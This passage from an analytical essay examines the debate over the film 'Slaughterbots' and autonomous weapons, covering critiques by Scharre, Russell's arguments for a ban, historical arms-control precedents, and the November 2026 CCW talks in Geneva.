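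His objection is stronger than it looks, because the area a drone can reach grows with the square of its range. Drones released from a single container with a range of 100 metres can reach about 0.03 square kilometres, which holds about 300 people in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre. With a range of eight kilometres, they can reach about 200 square kilometres and two million people, but if each drone then costs $1,000, the executive's $25 million buys 25,000 drones instead of 250,000. At the success rate assumed earlier, they would kill at most 20,000 people, even if no defence stopped any of them.

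The critic added that at 20 kilometres an hour the drones would need half an hour to spread over a radius of ten kilometres. By then the explosions, or the sight of so many drones, would have raised the alarm. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any time, and the rest would only have to take shelter until the batteries ran out. Where people expected attacks, they could cover the pavements, carry umbrellas or cricket bats, and above all stay inside.

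Aguirre called this highly speculative. He said it assumed that attackers would improve little while defenders protected every soft target, and that even then people would spend heavily and live in fear. The critic answered that anyone who imagines better attacks should also imagine better defences. Carrying microdrones on larger drones, as the four authors had predicted, would overcome the limit on range, but a carrier costs more and is easier to see and shoot down. The critic conceded that people would not take his precautions in ordinary peacetime, when a surprise attack would do most harm. Kherson's experience supports both arguments, since its people have survived by living much as the critic described, but with considerable hardship.

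### Terrorists

In the opening of his critique, carried by CNAS (2017), Scharre describes the film's central premise as militaries building the microdrones and terrorists quickly getting hold of them, "resulting in mass killings worldwide". He did not think that armies would guard such weapons so badly. He found small attacks more plausible, and compared homemade autonomous drones with the cars that terrorists drive into crowds, which governments cannot keep out of their hands either. Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark answered that terrorists could obtain many drones and use them together. Tegmark has since repeated the warning. In *MIT Professor Warns That Cartels Could Use “Slaughterbots” to Evade Justice*, Al-Sibai reports his view that weapons now in development for armies may soon reach civilians.

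In his rejoinder, Scharre, of CNAS, discussed two attacks from the first weeks of 2018. One group launched 13 homemade drones (31, according to Turchin) at a Russian air base in Syria, and another sent three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. Scharre predicted more and larger attacks of this kind, with more autonomy and eventually with drones that cooperate. But he thought such groups were unlikely ever to reach a scale at which the drones could reasonably be called weapons of mass destruction.

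Almost nine years later, most of that forecast has held up. Armed groups use drones more. The Islamic State had already dropped bombs from small ones, and somebody tried to assassinate Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two exploding drones in August 2018. Rebels in Myanmar, jihadists in the Sahel and Mexican drug cartels have since started using them. The attacks have also grown larger. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* describes how 18 drones and seven cruise missiles got past Saudi Arabia's advanced air defences in September 2019 and hit the oil installations at Abqaiq and Khurais, halving the country's output. Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed responsibility, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran.

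There is less evidence for the prediction about autonomy. The drones that hit the Saudi oil sites were probably not fully autonomous, since they did not communicate with one another to choose particular tanks or buildings. Armies or state-backed forces carried out the autonomous killings described in the previous section. No armed group has killed thousands of people with drones. Scharre expected this, but it could also be because the weapons in the film do not yet exist in quantity, so it does not show what terrorists would do if they were widely available.

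The exchange under Aguirre's essay came closest to agreement on this question. The critic argued that hundreds of thousands of autonomous killing machines were "quite industrially significant" and beyond the means of any non-state group, and that no military would build them and then lose them to terrorists. Aguirre accepted much of this. For attacks with more than a thousand casualties, he thought small states that make or buy such weapons were a "far greater risk" than any terrorist group. But he argued that the weapons would spread, because manufacturers would export them, as Chinese and Turkish firms already export drones to regions at war, and because states pass weapons on, as Syria did to Hezbollah. He also cited the American programme that secured weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union, whose history includes actual losses as well as close calls.

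In his answer, Aguirre gives up the most vivid part of the film as the most likely route to mass killing, which strengthens the case. A small state can afford $25 million, can buy from a foreign factory, and may have a minority or a neighbour that it wants to destroy. This scenario requires neither a careless army nor a terrorist group with the skills of a general staff. Such a state would still need somebody to make the weapons in bulk, so the argument again depends on production and on whether a treaty could limit it.

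### Scharre in October 2025

Although Scharre had doubts about the film, he did not approve of autonomous weapons. Aguirre's essay cites Scharre's dissertation, in which he concluded that widespread use of the weapons was "likely to undermine stability because of the risk of unintended lethal engagements" and recommended regulation. In an interview recorded on 23 and 24 October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he compared the spread of autonomy in armies to carmakers' progress towards a fully self-driving car, one function at a time. Militaries are automating how they find targets, process the information and present it to commanders, as well as the missiles and drones that could carry out the attack.

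If he is right, governments may never have to decide at any one point whether to mass-produce slaughterbots. They could end up with something similar by upgrading, year after year, the drones they already make by the million. That makes the film's first assumption less far-fetched than it looked in 2017, but it does not make armies any more likely to want a weapon for massacring civilians.

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, summarises Scharre's main worry as a "battlefield singularity", the point at which war becomes too fast for people to keep up with. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, also told her about watching a possible target through his rifle scope as a sniper in Afghanistan. The experience convinced him that human judgement, though flawed, is the only thing that keeps war from losing its humanity entirely.

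## From a fictional film to a real ban

Scharre respected human judgement but did not support the treaty that Russell calls for at the end of the film. A viewer who wants a ban after watching "Slaughterbots" has concluded both that the weapons on screen are a real danger and that a ban would reduce it. Someone can accept that the danger is real and still think a treaty would be useless against it.

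### What the film can show

At the start of his critique, which CNAS carries, Scharre called the film "very much science fiction". He complained that it works as propaganda but fails as an argument. The film is propaganda in the ordinary sense, since campaigners made it to win support for a policy, but propaganda can be accurate. The charge that it fails as an argument is more serious.

A film can make a danger vivid, but it cannot prove that the danger is possible or show that it is likely. Animators drew every drone in "Slaughterbots" and could have drawn something impossible just as convincingly. The evidence that the danger is possible comes from elsewhere, such as the Swiss test of a 3-gram charge. The van, the lecture hall and the video that the victims shared make the story more gripping, but each added detail makes that exact story less probable.

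Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark replied that autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction, which is a claim about the weapons rather than the plot. Russell had told Crowder that he wanted the film to make the campaigners' warning clear. If the film only illustrates an argument that its makers set out elsewhere, it is unfair to fault it for not proving the premises. But Scharre's criticism still holds against the film as a case for a ban, because nobody in the story tries to write or enforce a treaty, so viewers learn nothing about whether one would have prevented the killings.

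### How people took it

Russell wrote in a 2022 essay for Issues in Science and Technology that many of his colleagues in AI thought the executive's sales pitch was real. He thought this revealed something about the state of the technology in 2017. He doesn't say how many colleagues made the mistake, and the scene copies a familiar kind of product launch. Still, they were well placed to recognise an impossible machine, and this one evidently didn't seem impossible to them.

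After Russell's presentation in Geneva, the Russian ambassador asked angrily, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" Less than nine years later, if the investigators in Zaporizhzhia are right, a Russian drone chose its own target and killed three people. It was not a microdrone like those in the film, so the ambassador may yet prove right about that particular weapon, but he was badly wrong about autonomous weapons in general.

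The press liked the film. Russell quotes a CNN article that called it "the most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017", and he was pleased that stills from it gradually replaced Terminators in news stories. This corrected the misunderstanding that had made him want a film.

It is harder to tell whether the film changed anyone's mind about the weapons. The closest experiments used other fiction. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, who summarised their study for Good Authority, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked people what they thought of autonomous weapons and which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that science fiction was fresh in their minds when they gave their opinions, and half answered them afterwards. Neither the order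 of the questions nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, but answering the film questions first strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers.

Carpenter had tested the label before, in a YouGov survey described on the blog Duck of Minerva. She asked 500 Americans about a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons" and another 500 about a campaign to stop "killer robots". The answers differed by less than the margin of error, which is about six percentage points for groups of that size, so the test rules out a large effect but could have missed a small one. The reasons given for the weapons seem to matter more than the label. Michael Horowitz reported in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016)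 that support rises when the question presents the weapons as more necessary.

Fiction can change political attitudes in other ways. *It's the end of the world and they know it* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Unlike a Hollywood film, "Slaughterbots" is about the policy question itself and ends with an expert asking for support, so it could move people more or less than the *Terminator* films did.

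The surveys weaken the accusation that campaigners frightened the public into opposing the weapons. Few of Young and Carpenter's respondents gave science fiction as a reason for their fears, and Russell's essay cites a poll in which 61% of adults across 28 countries favoured a ban. Public opinion was not the obstacle to a treaty. The Future of Life Institute still released a sequel in late 2021, "Slaughterbots – if human: kill()", which shows further attacks on civilians. It asked viewers to press their governments for binding rules, but that year's round of talks also failed.

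### What a ban could stop

Scharre's main objection to a ban was that terrorists could build crude autonomous weapons from parts anyone can buy. The Cipher Brief's *Killer robots drive concern odds ban less clear* adds that a ban could be counterproductive if it stopped law-abiding countries from using automation to defend themselves.

Russell accepts that no treaty can stop small-scale production, but he doesn't think it matters much. He told Crowder that someone with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots". Autonomy becomes necessary only for tens of thousands of drones, which require a factory. In his 2019 interview with Breaking Defense, he argued that a treaty would stop countries and companies from producing swarms openly. Inspectors could look for secret production, perhaps on the model of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

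Russell chose the chemical weapons treaty as a model because chemical weapons are also easy to make. Anyone can find the recipes online, but the treaty keeps large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies have to help enforce it. If someone orders 500 tons of an ingredient for a chemical weapon, the company must find out who they are before shipping it. Russell wanted drone makers to check their customers and report large orders in the same way.

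This is a good answer to Scharre on terrorists, but inspecting drone factories would be harder than inspecting chemical plants. An order for 500 tons of a nerve agent's ingredients is suspicious in itself, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine running different software. Ukraine and Russia already make small armed drones by the million, and an inspector in one of their factories could count the drones but could not know what software an army would load next month. A factory full of small armed drones would have looked like evidence of a forbidden programme when Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark wrote their reply, but it no longer does.

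The worry about defence is easier to answer. Interceptors that attack only drones or missiles do not select people as targets, so a ban on antipersonnel weapons could still allow them.

Scharre also doubted whether a ban would cover the film's drones, which he called "fairly discriminate". Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* likewise credits the drones with distinction, the legal duty to tell military targets from civilian ones. That confuses accuracy with lawfulness. The drones kill the students their owners chose, but those students are civilians, and the laws of war already forbid attacking them.

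Scharre had a better point, because much of the campaign for a ban relied on the fear that machines would kill the wrong people. In the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017), he observed that the debate was largely about how accurate such weapons might be. A treaty that banned only inaccurate weapons would not cover the film's drones. Russell came to a similar view, and in his 2022 essay he called the focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake". A treaty against any weapon that selects and attacks people without further human intervention would cover the drones, except perhaps when an attacker loads a single known face, since a lawyer could argue that a human selected the target.

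### Biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines

The four authors said history contradicted Scharre's view of bans. Biological weapons are Russell's favourite precedent. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that such weapons, once perfected, would be a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. President Richard Nixon became convinced that biological weapons would make the United States less secure and renounced them in 1969, without waiting for any other country. Britain helped start the negotiations that produced the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell hopes both governments will eventually see that the same argument applies to swarms.

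Nixon gave up little, however, because he and his advisers had concluded that biological weapons met no important American military need. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme remained secret until defectors described it, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Russell had told Crowder that the convention's lack of verification was "a big weakness". The Soviet case supports his demand for inspections, but it also shows that a ban alone did not restrain a determined superpower.

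The chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, and its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over its declared stocks. Its forces then used sarin and chlorine again. In his Mind Matters article, Robert Marks takes Syria's conduct as proof that treaties "are only of use among the honorable". Russell regarded Syria as a success for the treaty, because the international community "comes down on them extremely hard" when a country cheats. He was too generous, since the chemical attacks continued after the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, and Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

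Even so, chemical weapons caused only a small fraction of the deaths in Syria's civil war, and the government had to produce them in secret. Autonomous weapons are dangerous mainly in large numbers, so a treaty that kept the numbers down would achieve most of what Russell wants.

The landmine ban is a less encouraging precedent. Six non-governmental organisations began the campaign that led to the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines. More than 160 states joined, although the United States, Russia and China did not, and the open trade in mines almost disappeared. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which had kept to the treaty for years, gave notice that they were leaving because they feared a Russian invasion and wanted mines to slow it down.

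Scharre later studied the question with Megan Lamberth in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, which CNAS published in October 2022. They argue that arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and political and social conditions determine whether they can make restraint work. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably unachievable but that narrower agreements may be possible.

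Microdrones for massacring civilians are a promising candidate for a ban because they are horrible and of little use to a major power. Autonomy in general is a poor candidate because armies that face constant jamming badly want it. The four authors were right that some weapons bans have worked. But the bans they cited worked best on weapons that armies could do without, and a ban on all autonomous weapons would require them to give up much more.

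### Banning only the small ones

Russell has a less demanding fallback. In late 2019, Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. After some fruitless debate, they considered requiring autonomous weapons to have a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would rule out small antipersonnel weapons.

A ban on autonomous weapons would have a precedent from 1868. An engineer in Russia had devised a musket ball that burst inside its victim, and the country's diplomats feared an arms race. They convened a conference in St Petersburg, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell writes that the ban still holds, "at least approximately".

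A similar limit would let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so they would have less reason to refuse. It would also target the film's drones. But it might not cover the autonomous weapons that armies have bought. The Kargu-2, with its three-pound charge, would probably be legal under any limit that allowed larger weapons. A weight limit also wouldn't solve the problem of inspection, because a small piloted drone would still look like a small autonomous one, unless the treaty banned both.

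Russell thought the compromise "better than nothing" but "far from ideal". Governments would in effect be accepting that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit to sell cheaper and more agile weapons, and a black market would probably appear. He believes that the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. The chemical ban even forbids the use in war of irritants that many countries allow their police to use.

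### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's members had a chance to start negotiating a treaty at their Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set that year as the deadline. In October an Irish-led coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, had called for a strict mandate to negotiate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays *Guardian* reporting, the coalition wanted experts to draft a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules, and Britain did not support the coalition's statement.

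Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That was not enough, because the CCW decides by consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the most ambitious plan, which was to finish a treaty within a year. Most states preferred to aim for 2028.

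Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority's text shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed. By Thursday evening, the main provisions were in brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, because the United States and Russia had objected to them. During Friday night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and settled for "an instrument". At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia rejected both phrases and they were removed by half past three.

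The final text commits states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and leaves that instrument's legal status unsettled. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty. Tegmark was scathing, saying that states had agreed it was enough to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", even as the weapons made atrocities possible.

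The agreed text prohibits nothing, so it would not stop anyone from building the film's drones. Some of the drafts that states discussed that week would have done little more. One would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". Existing law already forbids massacring students, but it does not forbid the drone used in the film to do it. The CCW is also poorly suited to the ban Russell wants. It applies to armed conflict, while the film's attackers strike a country that seems to be at peace. Its present protocols restrict how armies use certain weapons, and sometimes whether they may transfer them, but Russell's inspectors would have to monitor production.

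Russell had expected much of this. In December 2017 he told Crowder that the odds of a ban within ten years were "less than 50/50" and that Russia was the country most likely to obstruct the talks. By 2022 he expected supporters to move to the UN General Assembly, which does not need unanimity, or to leave the UN altogether, as the campaigners against landmines had done. Løvold now also recommends looking elsewhere.

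A treaty made that way could be stronger because its opponents could not veto the text, but they would not have to join it. The General Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban in 1996, and it has still not entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid this problem by taking effect among whichever states joined, but its value would then depend heavily on which states those were. If China and Turkey, whose firms already export drones, stayed out, the kind of small state that worried Aguirre most could still buy the weapons from those firms.
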